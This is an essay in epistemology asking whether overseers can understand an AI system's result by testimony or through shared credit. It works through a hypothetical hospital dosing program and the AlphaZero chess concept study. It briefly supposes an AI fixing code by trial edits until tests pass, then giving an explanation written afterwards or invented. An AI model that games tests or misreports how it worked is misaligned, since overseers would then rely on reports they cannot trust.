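# Whether understanding can be distributed across AI systems and human overseers

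## Knowledge, understanding and the overseer's problem

In epistemology, the philosophy of knowledge, to understand something is roughly to grasp why or how it is so. Most philosophers who write about understanding treat it as a state of one person's mind. That view is harder to apply to AI systems and their overseers, the people responsible for judging, approving or correcting what the systems do or conclude. AI systems produce results, and explanations of those results, that overseers could not have produced and may not fully follow. Overseers may need to understand a result themselves before they act on it, or it may be enough for the understanding to be distributed between them and the AI system.

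### The dosing program

A hypothetical case helps distinguish the possibilities. A hospital uses a program to calculate doses of an antibiotic that leaves the body through the kidneys. People whose kidneys work poorly need less of it, so the program adjusts each dose to a blood test of kidney function. For some months, a few patients have received far too much. The hospital gives the code to an AI system, which rewrites it and explains that the old program assumed a normal value whenever a test result was late, so patients with failing kidneys and late results got the dose for healthy kidneys. The new program calculates no dose until the result arrives and alerts a doctor, who sets the dose by hand. The overseer is the hospital's head of medication safety, who must approve the change before it goes live.

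She might know that the change is right. Suppose she runs two years of past prescriptions through both programs and asks pharmacists to work out by hand every dose on which the two disagree, and the new program is right each time. She then has an excellent reason to approve the change, even if she never opened the explanation or couldn't understand it.

She might also understand why the change is right, because she sees how a filled-in value leads to an overdose and how waiting for the real value prevents it. And she might understand how the AI system reached its answer. It may have traced the missing value through the code line by line, or it may have tried one edit after another until the known overdoses disappeared and generated the explanation afterwards.

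She can have any of these while lacking others. The replay gives her knowledge but neither sort of understanding. If she reads the faulty line herself, she can understand why patients got too much without knowing how the AI system found the line. A complete log of the work might show her that the system tried forty edits and kept the one that passed the hospital's tests. She would then understand how the system arrived at its fix, but not why patients got too much. If the tests cover too little, she also wouldn't know whether the change is safe.

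The difficult case is one in which the overseer understands why the change is right without knowing that it is right. She could certainly understand the old fault without knowing that the rewrite is safe, since the rewrite may have altered other lines too, but understanding the fault is different from understanding why the change is right. Philosophers disagree about whether anyone can understand why something is so without knowing that it is so, and the answer depends on what understanding and knowledge each require.

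### Knowledge and testimony

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* sets out the traditional analysis, on which a person knows a claim if and only if the claim is true, the person believes it, and the person is justified in believing it. The problem is that someone can meet all three conditions and still be right only by luck. Suppose the overseer replays the prescriptions through an earlier draft by mistake and concludes that the final version is safe. It is safe, and she had a reason to think so, but she is right by accident. Philosophers call such examples Gettier cases, after Edmund Gettier, and most philosophers deny that the person in the example knows the claim.

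Much knowledge rests on testimony, which is someone's word taken as a ground for belief. Whether an AI system's explanation counts as testimony depends on how demanding the definition is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* collects several definitions. C. A. J. Coady's requires that the speaker have the competence or credentials to speak truly on the matter, and that the statement be evidence, offered as such to people who need it. Graham's depends on what the speaker intends and believes, so applying it to software would first require settling whether software intends or believes anything. Lackey's has one half for speakers and another for hearers, and under the hearer's half, an act of communication is testimony if the hearer reasonably takes it to convey the information. That half most easily fits an AI system's explanation to an overseer,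 though a strict reader could still object that a program performs no acts of communication.

If the overseer took the explanation on trust, she would be in epistemic dependence, meaning that her knowledge or understanding would rest on another party's work or abilities. Dependence comes in degrees, and checking tends to shift it from one party to another. When she replays the prescriptions, she depends less on the AI system and more on the pharmacists who worked out the doses by hand.

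### Kinds of understanding

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology* distinguishes understanding why something is so, such as why a house burned down, from objectual understanding, which is understanding a whole subject or body of information, such as politics or the theory of relativity. There is also understanding *that* something is so, as when John understands that he has to meet Harold at two, which often amounts to little more than knowing it. An overseer who sees how late blood tests led to overdoses understands why the overdoses happened. To understand kidney dosing as a subject, she would need to know much more, including how the kidneys clear other drugs and how age and weight affect dosing. Understanding why is what matters when she signs, so "understanding" means understanding why from here on.

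Theories complicate matters because people normally use a theory to understand something else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) reports John Greco's distinction between the object of understanding and its vehicle. A good map of Midtown Manhattan is a vehicle for understanding the streets, which are the object. But one can also study the map itself, including its colours and scale, and one can likewise study a theory to learn what it claims and what follows from it. The AI system's explanation can be either vehicle or object. The overseer can use it to understand what went wrong in the program, or she can merely understand the explanation itself, which is possible even if the explanation is entirely false.

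Understanding why something happened does not allow for falsehood in this way. Duncan Pritchard points out that someone who blames an arsonist for a fire caused by faulty wiring does not understand why the house burned down. It is less clear whether understanding a whole subject allows for falsehood. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives two of Catherine Elgin's examples: a second-grader who thinks that human beings descended from apes, and Copernicus, who thought the Earth's orbit was circular. Both are wrong on a central point, yet both seem to understand something. Pritchard answers that a person can use a simplification without believing it, as scientists do with the ideal gas law. That seems less convincing for the child, who presumably believes what she says. But it fits the hospital case rather well. Any explanation short enough for a busy overseer will leave things out, which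 is acceptable as long as she can recognize a simplification.

### What grasping adds

Boyd's *Group Understanding* offers a "minimal conception" of understanding with three conditions. The person must have a representation of the claim and of reasons that support it. The representation must be right, meaning that the claim is true or the representation accurately mirrors reality. And the person must grasp how those reasons relate to the claim. Boyd takes these conditions to be necessary and leaves open whether they are sufficient. They also allow for degrees of understanding, since one person may have more of the reasons, or see more of the connections between them, than another.

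For the overseer, representation means having the explanation in her head, not just in an unopened file on the hospital's server. It is harder for her to be sure that the explanation is right, because a wrong one can feel just as good. Grimm (2006), in *Is Understanding A Species Of Knowledge?*, describes someone who finds a refrigerator warm and dark, notices that it is unplugged, and concludes that this is why it stopped. In fact a short circuit stopped it, and somebody unplugged it afterwards for fear of fire. Frank Keil's psychological research, summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, shows that people often think they understand how a helicopter gets its lift, or how pedals drive a bicycle, when they do not. So the overseer's feeling that she understands the explanation is weak evidence that she does.

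Grasping is the condition that testimony most conspicuously leaves unmet. One day none of the gauges in Grimm's 1991 Volkswagen work, and the mechanic blames a bad ignition switch. Grimm now has every reason to accept that the switch is the cause, but he still cannot see how a switch could stop the gauges from working. Further testimony does not obviously help. A student can accept each step of a proof on the teacher's word, along with every remark about how the steps connect, without seeing why the theorem holds. Grimm suggests, following James Woodward, that the missing element is the ability to answer questions about what would have happened if things had been different. For example, an overseer who grasps why the patient received too much can say, without looking anything up, that this would not have happened if the laboratory had been quicker, or if the patient's kidneys had been healthy.

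Grimm reports and largely accepts the objection that the driver with the dead gauges does understand something, namely that the gauges would have worked with a good switch. On that view, the driver and the mechanic differ in how deeply they understand, and an overseer who has only the one-line explanation may already have a minimal understanding.

Alison Hills gives a fuller list of what a person who grasps an explanation can do. Boyd quotes her six abilities, with the proviso that understanding involves some or all of them. In the hospital they look like this:

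1. *Following someone else's explanation.* The overseer reads the AI system's account and sees how a filled-in value produces an overdose.
2. *Explaining the matter in her own words.* She tells a ward nurse what went wrong without reading from the page.
3. *Drawing the conclusion from the reason.* Told only that the program fills in a normal value when a test is late, she works out that some patients with failing kidneys will get too much.
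4. *Drawing a similar conclusion from a similar reason.* Told that another program fills in an average adult weight when nobody has weighed the patient, she works out that small patients will get too much and large ones too little.
5. *Supplying the reason when given the conclusion.* The hospital's board asks why patients received overdoses, and she gives the correct cause.
6. *Supplying a similar reason for a similar conclusion.* She hears that a children's ward overdoses its smallest patients only on days when the scales are broken, and she suspects a filled-in weight.

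These six are not equally good tests. An overseer with a decent memory and a knack for paraphrase could pass the second and fifth without understanding the explanation, and nobody else can observe the first. The fourth and sixth are much harder to fake, because the AI system's explanation does not contain the answers. None of the six requires her to have found the fault herself, so she can understand an explanation that she could never have discovered. If understanding did require discovery, few overseers would understand anything an advanced system produced.

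So grasping an explanation means seeing how the reasons support the conclusion well enough to explain it, draw inferences from it and apply it to similar cases. Kareem Khalifa, whom Boyd also cites, would add the ability to tell a good explanation from its rivals. The overseer should be able to give some reason for thinking that the filled-in values caused the overdoses rather than, say, nurses typing in the wrong figures.

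### Is understanding a kind of knowledge?

Philosophers of science have mostly assumed that understanding is a kind of knowledge, usually knowledge of causes, but several epistemologists have denied this. Zagzebski (2001), in *Recovering Understanding*, holds that people understand structures, such as a car, a piece of music, a person's character or a web of causes, rather than propositions. She also holds that understanding is transparent, meaning that anyone who understands something also understands that they do, whereas one can know something without knowing that one knows it. Grimm's main objection is that if all understanding were transparent, nobody could be fooled in the way that the owner of the refrigerator was. Our understanding of concepts may be transparent, as he allows, but our understanding of how refrigerators or dosing programs work is not.

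Jonathan Kvanvig's case for separating understanding from knowledge is harder to dismiss. He agrees that understanding requires truth, but thinks people can gain it through the kind of luck that rules out knowledge. In his example, a reader happens to pick up an accurate book about how the Comanches came to dominate the southern plains, when most books on the subject are full of errors. Kvanvig thinks the reader understands but does not know. Grimm thinks the case depends on how the book came to be accurate. If its author generalised from a single sample and was right by chance, the author does not understand why the Comanches dominated the plains, and it is hard to see how a reader could get that understanding from the book. If the author was reliable and the reader was merely lucky in choosing the book, Grimm thinks the reader may well have knowledge too. He borrows an example from John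 Hawthorne in which six children pick books at random and only one of the books gives the right capital of Austria. When people are asked which child knows the capital, they name the one whose book gave Vienna.

The disagreement becomes practical when an AI system takes the author's place. If the system often produces plausible explanations with no sound basis, but this one happens to be correct, then on Kvanvig's view the overseer who grasps it understands why patients got too much. On Grimm's view she does not, however well she does on Hills's list, until she has a better connection to the facts, which she could get by reading the code. Grimm's view seems safer for a hospital, because an overseer who relies on such a system will grasp its next explanation just as easily, and that one may be wrong.

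Finnur Dellsén offers the best candidate for understanding without knowledge. If the overseer has correctly grasped how the program failed and then receives a misleading report that the AI system is unreliable, she arguably no longer knows how the program failed. On Dellsén's view, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, she still understands how it failed.

The dispute matters for sharing because knowledge is so easy to share. One person can give another the time of a train just by telling them. If understanding is knowledge, it might be shared the same way, and Boyd, who takes no side, notes that group understanding would then be a special case of group knowledge. But Grimm's view that understanding is knowledge does not imply that an overseer can gain it just by being told. He concedes that a person can accept many claims without grasping anything, and he keeps understanding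 within knowledge only by allowing that some beliefs are richer than others. His model is a priori knowledge, which does not rest on experience. Someone who accepts that 2 + 2 = 4 on an authority's word knows it, but not in the way of someone who sees that it could not be otherwise. So understanding may be a kind of knowledge that telling alone does not deliver, which is what many philosophers already believe about testimony. Sullivan, in *Understanding*, would narrow the gap between understanding and ordinary knowledge. She argues that both involve the same kind of abilities, so understanding why requires no special know-how.

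In the hospital example, suppose the overseer has only the first two of Hills's abilities. A programmer on her staff can follow the code but knows nothing about kidneys. A kidney specialist knows why the doses were dangerous but cannot read the code, and only the AI system's explanation connects what the two of them know. It is unclear whether anyone here understands why the change is right. This raises the question of whether understanding has to belong to a single person, or whether several people, perhaps together with an AI system, can hold it between them. The change also needs approval, and patients will need doses tonight, so a second question is what permits an overseer to rely on an AI system's result when she does not understand it. John Hardwig argued in 1985 that it can be rational to believe experts without seeing their evidence, but he had human experts in mind.

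## Whether an explanation can hand over understanding

If the hospital's overseer takes the AI system's explanation on trust, she can come to know that late test results caused the overdoses. It is less clear whether trust can also give her an understanding of why the overdoses happened. Philosophers have mostly asked this about human speakers, and their standard answer is no, because a hearer can get knowledge from a speaker but has to grasp the explanation herself.

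### The standard view

Linda Zagzebski, Alison Hills and Duncan Pritchard are the best-known defenders of this answer. Zagzebski allows that a good teacher can recreate the conditions that produce understanding and hope that the student acquires it, but she writes that "The person's own mind has to do the 'work' of understanding" (quoted in Boyd 2017, *Testifying Understanding*). Hills grants that testimony can justify a belief, but thinks it is usually a poor way to acquire understanding. Pritchard imagines telling his young son that faulty wiring burned their house down. The boy now knows the cause, but he has no idea how faulty wiring could start a fire, so Pritchard thinks the boy does not understand why the house burned down.

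Hazlett, in *Understanding and Testimony*, is less sure that this case separates knowing from understanding. Someone in the boy's position could just as naturally say that he doesn't really know why the house burned down, or that he understands why it burned down but not how the fire started.

The standard view has more behind it than this one example, though. Malfatti (2019), in *Can Testimony Generate Understanding?*, explains its appeal with a penalty kick. A player on the bench can listen to excellent advice about striking the ball, follow all of it and believe every word, and still have to get up and kick before learning how to score. If grasping is an ability too, an explanation can only be advice. As an argument, the view looks like this:

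1. To understand why something is so, a hearer must grasp how the reasons support it.
2. Grasping requires abilities, such as drawing inferences from an explanation and applying it to similar cases.
3. A speaker cannot give a hearer these abilities by telling them something.
4. A hearer can get something by testimony only if the speaker's telling supplies everything it requires.
5. Therefore a hearer cannot get understanding by testimony.

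The conclusion depends on the fourth premise, which is false as stated. Hazlett points out that knowledge also requires things no speaker can supply. A patient can't learn from a doctor that her blood pressure is high unless she has the concept of blood pressure and can infer the obvious consequences of what she knows, and the doctor's statement doesn't give her that concept or that ability. So the fourth premise would rule out knowledge by testimony, which the standard view takes for granted.

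A defender can repair the argument by claiming that understanding consists of these abilities rather than just requiring them. A speaker who cannot hand over the abilities then cannot hand over understanding either. Hazlett replies that people can predict what a climate policy would do *because* they understand why the climate is changing, so the abilities follow from the understanding. That is plausible, but it won't persuade anyone who thinks that understanding is the bundle of abilities. They can read the "because" as they would in "she can cross the lake because she can swim", which explains one ability by another.

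Hazlett also doubts that acquiring an ability always takes practice. The chef Jacques Pépin teaches people to judge a steak by comparing its firmness with that of the muscle below the thumb, which feels like rare meat when the thumb touches the index finger and like well-done meat when the thumb touches all four fingers. Anyone who hears this can do it the first time, but only because they already know how to press two things and compare how firm they are, and much of the debate is about what the hearer must already know or be able to do.

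### What the hearer already grasps

Boyd divides understanding into information, which a speaker can supply, and grasping, which the hearer must do. He argues that grasping sometimes takes no more effort than making sense of the speaker's sentence. In his main example, a baseball pitcher deliberately throws four bad balls, which sends the batter to first base. A newcomer who hears the reason may still have a lot to piece together, but someone who knows the game well and has never seen this tactic can understand it just by hearing that the batter is very good and the next one is weak.

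Some things are easy for almost anyone to understand, such as that a colleague left home early because of roadworks, while others are easy only for a particular person. Boyd describes an experienced boxer who hears that beating a left-hander is just like beating a right-hander, except that she has to counter the left instead of the right. She may need nothing more, whereas a beginner might have to spar. In both kinds of case, the hearer fits the new information into connections she already grasps, and Boyd concludes that testimony gives her the understanding itself.

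A pharmacist at the hospital who heard that the program fills in a normal value when a kidney test is late would probably understand at once why the overdoses happened. A member of the hospital's board could believe the same explanation and still understand almost nothing about them.

Defenders of the standard view can answer, correctly, that the pharmacist still does the grasping herself. But she also has to form her own belief when a colleague tells her the time of a train, and nobody denies that she learns the time by testimony. Boyd also considers the objection that explanations this short are too shallow to give anyone understanding. He replies that even if this is right about things anyone can follow, it doesn't apply to experts, who have the background to explain in depth what they have just heard.

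Boyd allows that when a subject is difficult for the hearer, the speaker may only be able to lay the groundwork for understanding. His reply therefore helps overseers most when an AI system's result falls within their expertise. Beyond that, its usefulness depends on how many results are hard to find but easy to follow once someone has pointed them out. The dosing fault is one such result, but most results may not be.

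*On Understanding and Testimony* (Malfatti, 2019) describes a case at the other extreme, taken from the philosophers Henk de Regt and Victor Gijsbers. An angel tells Newton in a dream that gravity is not a force but an effect of curved space-time. Newton is religious, so he trusts the angel and believes the claim. But he lacks the mathematics to do anything with it, and it contradicts much of what he has good reason to believe, so he understands gravity no better than before. Malfatti concludes that good explainers pay close attention to what their hearers already believe and adjust what they say accordingly.

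### Trust and testimony

Part of the disagreement is about what testimony is. On a simple picture, a speaker says something and the hearer believes it, but explaining also involves comparisons, answers to questions and arguments back and forth. Hazlett therefore identifies testimony by how the hearer depends on the speaker afterwards. The hearer would give up the view if the speaker lost credibility, may refer anyone who asks for evidence to the speaker, and may blame the speaker if the view turns out to be wrong. Hazlett thinks understanding gained from an explanation can have all these features.

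An overseer can depend on an AI system in much the same way. She may follow its explanation and still be ready to abandon it if she learns that the system has been inventing explanations elsewhere. Blaming the system makes less sense, though she could presumably blame the developer.

This dependence provides another argument for the standard view, because trust and understanding seem to conflict. *Trust and the epistemic goods* (Cardiff University, 2025) gives the example of a patient who takes a doctor's word that vaccines are safe. She seems to give up on working out for herself whether they are, and if she did work it out, she would no longer seem to need the doctor's word.

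Malfatti (2020), in *Can Testimony Transmit Understanding?*, argues that this argument can be resisted, as can the arguments from effort and from grasping. Gilbertson (2020), in *Understanding by Testimony*, replies that one of them has a stronger version that escapes her objection. He thinks the stronger version also fails, for a reason that suggests trust is not the obstacle to transmission. Because Malfatti only answers objections, Gilbertson adds a positive argument for transmission on her behalf and defends the view of understanding it depends on. He accepts that testimony can transmit understanding, but he also raises a new challenge to this claim and admits that a puzzle remains.

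The Cardiff piece treats trust differently. Someone who trusts a speaker for the sake of understanding need not believe what the speaker says, but only take a theory or model seriously as a way of exploring the world, as one might try on a new pair of glasses to see how things look through them. This makes sense only if people normally understand things by means of something else, as Malfatti thinks they do.

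### Understanding through a mediator

*Do We Deserve Credit for Everything We Understand?* (Malfatti, 2021) uses "epistemic mediator" to mean a theory, model, map or explanation through which someone understands a phenomenon, which is much the same thing as Greco's vehicle. A mediator gives someone understanding only if it meets four requirements.

Malfatti introduces the first with a historical example. Suppose you learn from a reliable source that the Sephardic Jews left the Iberian Peninsula in 1492. This puzzles you, because you believe they were well integrated in Spanish society and had lived peacefully beside Christians and Muslims for centuries. You accept the fact on the source's word, but it clashes with some of your beliefs and has no connection to the others. If someone asked why the Jews left, you would have no answer.

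Then you read a history of the period and learn that the Catholic Monarchs expelled the Jews by issuing the Alhambra Decree. You also learn that you were wrong about the earlier centuries, when Jews had suffered violence and persecution. The exodus now makes sense as the culmination of growing intolerance. You could explain it to someone else, and you might even guess that many Jews would have left eventually without the decree. This illustrates the *fitting* requirement that, through the mediator, the fact must come to cohere with the rest of what the person accepts and connect to it in the right way. Malfatti suggests that the abilities other philosophers associate with grasping may result from this fit.

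The reader must also understand the history itself well enough for her purposes, a requirement called *intelligibility*. An account intelligible to a historian may not be intelligible to a beginner.

*Rational endorsement* requires that the mediator be at least as good as any available alternative, given the person's evidence and best judgment. Malfatti's example is a conspiracy theory about the origin of COVID-19. Someone may follow it easily and find that it fits everything else they believe, but if they accept it over well-supported scientific theories, they don't understand how the pandemic began.

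People can also choose an account responsibly and still go wrong if every account they can find is bad. So Malfatti adds *adequacy*, which requires most of the beliefs a person forms from the mediator to be at least approximately true. The mediator may contain falsehoods, as an idealised model of a gas does, provided the person can tell which parts to take literally.

Fitting is important, but it does not make the other three requirements unnecessary. Malfatti's earlier *On Understanding and Testimony* describes a case in which fitting alone is not enough. A beginner in astronomy wonders why some planets seem to move backwards, and someone explains that they travel on small circles carried around the Earth by larger ones. The beginner knows too little to object, and her puzzlement disappears, but she still does not understand why the planets seem to move backwards.

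An overseer is in a similar position when she reads an AI system's explanation. She can judge fairly well whether she can follow it and whether it fits what she already believes. But whether it is rational to endorse the explanation, and whether it is adequate, may depend on alternatives and facts she doesn't know about.

### Teachers who do not understand

The mediator model also separates understanding a theory from understanding the world through it. Malfatti uses this distinction to argue that speakers can give others an understanding they lack themselves. In *Can Testimony Generate Understanding?*, she describes Lilith, a science teacher who denies that human beings are warming the planet. When her principal asks her to teach a seminar on climate change, Lilith reads the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate science. She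 teaches their content accurately because she thinks she has a duty to present the view of most scientists.

Lilith understands the theory very well. She knows what it claims and how the claims depend on one another, and she can use it to explain rising seas or predict when a glacier will disappear. But Malfatti denies that she understands climate change itself, because she has false beliefs about its cause. Even philosophers who don't think understanding requires truth have a reason to agree, because Lilith knows a better-supported theory and rejects it without having a good answer to it.

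Her students don't know any of this. Lilith never says "according to the theory", so they assume she believes what she says, and they believe it too. They come to understand and accept the theory, and through it they understand why temperatures are rising. In Malfatti's account, Lilith lacked only belief, which the students gain from her words.

One might object that Lilith merely passes along what climate scientists already understand. Malfatti replies with another story, in which Lilith's sister, who studies animal behaviour in India, mentions that rats are multiplying in the south of the country, and no scientist has paid much attention. Lilith works out that, if the theory is right, heat and water shortages may have killed off the cats that hunt the rats. If she is correct and tells her class, her students are apparently the first people to understand why there are so many rats, so no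 expert could have passed that understanding down to them.

The example still relies on the contested view that understanding something requires believing the relevant theory. Anyone who rejects that view could say that Lilith does understand climate change, and so gives her students only what she already has. The argument also requires Lilith to understand the theory, a condition that is easy to overlook when applying the argument to machines. Malfatti does not claim that a speaker who understands nothing can reliably teach a beginner.

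She does mention an easier case in a note. If hearers already partly understand a subject, a speaker may be able to advance their understanding with information that the speaker merely knows, or even just truly believes. Many overseers already have this partial understanding. A pharmacist who learns that the program fills in missing values can work out the rest herself, however little her source understands.

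So an AI system's explanation may be able to teach people whether or not the system understands anything, which is a separate dispute. Boyd's account might suggest otherwise, since he assumes for the sake of argument that a speaker must have the understanding that a hearer gets by testimony. But if Malfatti is right, the explanation can work as a mediator even if the system lacks that understanding, provided that it meets her four requirements for the person reading it.

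The system's understanding could still matter indirectly. When a teacher understands a theory, students have some reason to expect that her next answer will be right. An overseer who can't assume that an AI system understands what it explains needs other evidence that its explanations are adequate, such as a record of what people found when they checked earlier ones.

### Teaching grandmasters with AlphaZero

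In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) directly tested whether people can learn what an AI system has worked out on its own. They used AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that reached superhuman strength at chess by playing against itself. AlphaZero does not explain its moves in words, so the researchers searched its internal mathematical representations for chess concepts to teach, without knowing in advance what the concepts would be or where to look. They kept those that seemed new to human chess and that they could teach to another neural network with examples.

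They then recruited four grandmasters, who hold the highest title in chess. The players tried to solve positions that illustrated the concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new positions that illustrated the same concepts. All four improved. The journal version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), concludes that machine-guided discovery and teaching is possible "at the highest human level".

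Four players is a very small sample. The researchers compared each player with their own earlier performance, so some of the improvement could have come from getting used to strange positions. It is also unclear how much the grandmasters understood. Solving a new position is a good sign of understanding, because it resembles Hills's test of drawing a similar conclusion from a similar reason. But strong players can also develop a feel for a kind of move without being able to say why it works. Asking them to explain their choices, or to say how the best move would change if one piece stood elsewhere, would help distinguish understanding from such a feel.

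Still, the experiment is hard to reconcile with the idea that a teacher must understand something before anyone can learn it. The researchers did not need to know the concepts beforehand, and the lesson would have worked just as well if AlphaZero understood nothing about chess, because the grandmasters learned from its solutions. The lesson also depended heavily on the grandmasters' years of learning to see what matters in a position. An amateur who studied the same solutions might have learned very little.

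## Who deserves credit for understanding gained from an explanation

The grandmasters who learned from AlphaZero had to think hard about its solutions, but they probably wouldn't have found those solutions alone. How much credit they deserve depends on what credit is for. In epistemology, crediting someone with a success means, roughly, saying that it happened because of their abilities. If understanding is always to the credit of the person who has it, an overseer can't share the work of understanding with an AI system the way she can share the work of finding out what is true.

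### Credit for knowing

Ernest Sosa, John Greco and Wayne Riggs defend versions of the credit theory of knowledge, which holds that a person knows something only if they deserve credit for being right about it. Sosa requires the belief to be correct because of a competence the person exercised in suitable conditions. Greco requires the person's reliable abilities to be the most salient part of the explanation of why they believe the truth.

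The theory explains Gettier cases well. The overseer who replays the prescriptions through the wrong draft is careful, but her care does not explain why she is right about the final version. The theory also suggests why knowing is better than guessing correctly, since a basket scored through skill seems more valuable than one scored by luck.

Jennifer Lackey argues against the theory in *Why we don't deserve credit for everything we know* (2007). In her best-known example, Morris arrives at the railway station in Chicago and asks the first adult he sees how to get to the Sears Tower. The passer-by, who happens to be a lifelong resident, tells him it is two blocks east. Morris now knows where it is. But he is right because the passer-by knows Chicago, and he contributed little more than avoiding an obviously unreliable source.

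Riggs replies that Morris may not know where the tower is, because believing a random stranger is poor practice. Lackey answers that by this standard people would know very little. A passenger on a plane usually can't tell whether the woman in the next seat is lying about her name, and a pupil new to history can't tell whether the teacher has the dates right.

Greco and Sosa reply instead that people can share credit. A quarterback deserves some of the credit for a touchdown pass even though a teammate had to catch it, and perhaps Morris likewise deserves a little credit for his true belief. Lackey agrees that people can share credit, but she thinks a standard low enough to include Morris will also include people who are right by luck. She imagines a student, Isabella, who spends three days on a long proof. Her roommate secretly removes a negation sign one night and adds one somewhere else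 the next. The changes happen to cancel out, so Isabella reaches a true conclusion. Although her skill contributes far more to her success than Morris's does to his, only Morris has knowledge.

This seems only to confirm what the hospital case suggested, that people can know things through work that is mostly someone else's. Riggs gives a more useful reply in *Two problems of easy credit* (2009), where he distinguishes credit as praiseworthiness from credit as attributability. A success can be attributable to someone even if it was too easy to deserve praise. Whether or not this saves the credit theory, the distinction helps with AI systems, which may have impressive abilities without being something anyone can sensibly praise.

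### Pritchard's achievement claim

Duncan Pritchard accepts that people can know things without deserving much credit, but he thinks understanding is different. According to Carter and Gordon's *On Pritchard, Objectual Understanding and the Value Problem*, a key element of his argument is that understanding why something is so always involves a strong cognitive achievement. In the weak sense, as Whiting explains in *Epistemic Value and Achievement* (2012), an achievement is any success due to ability, even picking up a mug of tea. A strong achievement also requires overcoming a significant obstacle or using a significant level of ability. Pritchard thinks strong achievements are valuable for their own sake, and that this explains why people value understanding so highly.

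Duncan Pritchard argues that understanding is a cognitive achievement, partly by using the example of a boy who knows what caused a house fire but doesn't understand it. The boy's knowledge isn't his own achievement, because the credit belongs mainly to his father, who told him the cause. Knowledge without achievement therefore seems to be knowledge without understanding.

Pritchard also imagines a street full of people dressed as fire officers, where the owner of a burned house happens to ask the only real one what caused the fire. Pritchard thinks this luck prevents the owner from knowing the cause but not from understanding why the house burned down. The same kind of luck doesn't prevent achievement either. An archer who hits the target through skill has achieved something, even if an invisible force field protected every other target on the range.

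Whiting accepts both examples but denies that they show what Pritchard needs. At most, they show that understanding sometimes requires more than knowledge and resembles achievement in one respect. In many cases, understanding takes almost no effort or skill. A gardener sees slugs on his failing lettuces and understands why they are failing. A father sees his son knock over a glass of milk and understands, without having to work anything out, why there is milk on the floor. Understanding in these cases involves significant ability only if "significant" means very little.

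In another of Whiting's cases, the son works out that slugs are eating the lettuces and tells his father. The father now understands what is wrong, but the son did the work. Whiting compares the father to a novice archer who hits the target while an expert steadies his arm and corrects his posture. Pritchard himself says a hit like this is not the novice's achievement.

Whiting is probably right that understanding is not always an achievement, but understanding comes easily in his examples because the people in them already know what slugs do to lettuces. Likewise, the pharmacist's training lets her understand the dosing fault as soon as someone mentions the filled-in values. Following that one sentence was not an achievement, though her training may have been a considerable one.

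Whiting adds that achievement could at best explain why *coming* to understand something is valuable, not why understanding it is. That seems right for oversight, because what matters to patients is what the overseer can do with the explanation, not how hard she worked to follow it.

### Malfatti's three forms of dependence

Malfatti argues that understanding isn't always mainly the hearer's own doing. If it were, Pritchard's claim would still matter, even when understanding came easily. On the view she rejects, understanding is like a winning shot by Roger Federer, whose team helped him become a great player but doesn't share the credit for the shot. She thinks understanding can be more like a goal in football, where a brilliant pass may deserve as much credit as the kick that follows it. To show this, she distinguishes three ways of depending on another person, first for knowledge and then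 for understanding.

Malfatti calls one kind of dependence *phylogenetic*, because it belongs to the history of how someone came to know something. For example, a traveller waiting for a flight tells a stranger that the gate has changed. The stranger has good reason to think the old gate is right, and missing the flight would have serious consequences, so he checks the screen himself. He wouldn't have looked if the traveller had said nothing. But once he has read the screen, his knowledge is based on what he saw, and Malfatti gives him the credit for it.

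*Synchronic* dependence continues after the person has learned something. Suppose a pillar hides half the stage from someone watching *Othello*, and the old lady in the next seat whispers that Othello has just killed Desdemona. The listener believes her and so knows it too, but has only her word as evidence. If her reasons were bad, the listener wouldn't know it either. Malfatti gives the old lady most of the credit.

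The remaining form, which Malfatti writes as *phylogenetic\**, arises when one person leads another through every step of a discovery. The police find a woman dead in London, and Sherlock Holmes concludes that she had travelled from Cardiff within the last few hours. Watson asks how he knows. Holmes explains that her coat is damp, even under its turned-up collar, although London has had no rain. Her umbrella is dry, so the wind must have been too strong for her to open it. The coat has not had time to dry, and Cardiff is the place within a few hours' travel that had heavy rain and strong wind. Watson now has all of Holmes's reasons and no longer needs to take his word for the conclusion. Yet he would never have reached it by himself, and Malfatti again gives the credit to the person he learned from.

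She then finds all three in understanding. In one story, Werner Heisenberg was walking in a park at night when he saw a man disappear between two streetlamps, and it occurred to him that electrons might really do what the man only seemed to do. His understanding depended on the passer-by phylogenetically, but nobody would credit the passer-by with quantum mechanics. Holmes, by contrast, could lead Watson all the way to understanding a death by giving him a theory that nobody else could have devised. A good guide can help with each of the mediator model's four requirements, for instance by showing why a rival theory makes no sense.

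The synchronic case is the most important one for overseers. At a second crime scene, the police find a woman strangled and hidden in the chimney of a fourth-floor flat, apparently locked from the inside. Holmes considers the possible explanations and decides that an escaped orangutan climbed in through the window, killed her, hid her body and left the way it came. He is right. Watson understands and accepts the theory, and everything about the scene now makes sense to him. But he has not compared it with any other theory, and he trusts Holmes that it is the best one.

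Malfatti thinks that Watson understands the woman's death and that his understanding still depends on Holmes's. She gives Watson some credit, because nobody else could understand the theory for him, but she gives most of it to Holmes, who found the theory and ruled out its rivals.

Someone who agrees with Pritchard could accept much of this but not the conclusion. Holmes deserves the credit for discovering the theory, but Watson's grasp of it may still be due to Watson. Malfatti seems right that Holmes deserves more credit if credit means praise. If it means attributability, who deserves it depends on whether one is explaining how a correct theory became available or how Watson came to grasp it. Malfatti makes a good case that Watson's understanding depends on Holmes, but she doesn't show, or claim to show, that Holmes can grasp the theory for him.

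### What Watson can leave to Holmes

Malfatti expects her opponents to object most strongly to Watson's trusting Holmes to compare the explanations. On the model of understanding she takes from Kareem Khalifa, someone who understands an event should know its admissible explanations, be able to compare them, and pick the one with the best evidence. Watson can't do this. If a policeman suggested that a burglar had come through the window, Watson could only answer that Holmes had presumably thought of that. Her opponents would therefore conclude that Watson does not reasonably accept Holmes's theory and does not understand the death.

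Malfatti replies that understanding comes in degrees. Watson would understand the death better if he could compare the theories himself, but he already understands it to some extent because he has grasped the correct theory. If general relativity were the final truth about gravity, she argues, it would be very odd to say that people who have mastered it don't understand gravity *at all* because they can't list the alternatives Einstein rejected.

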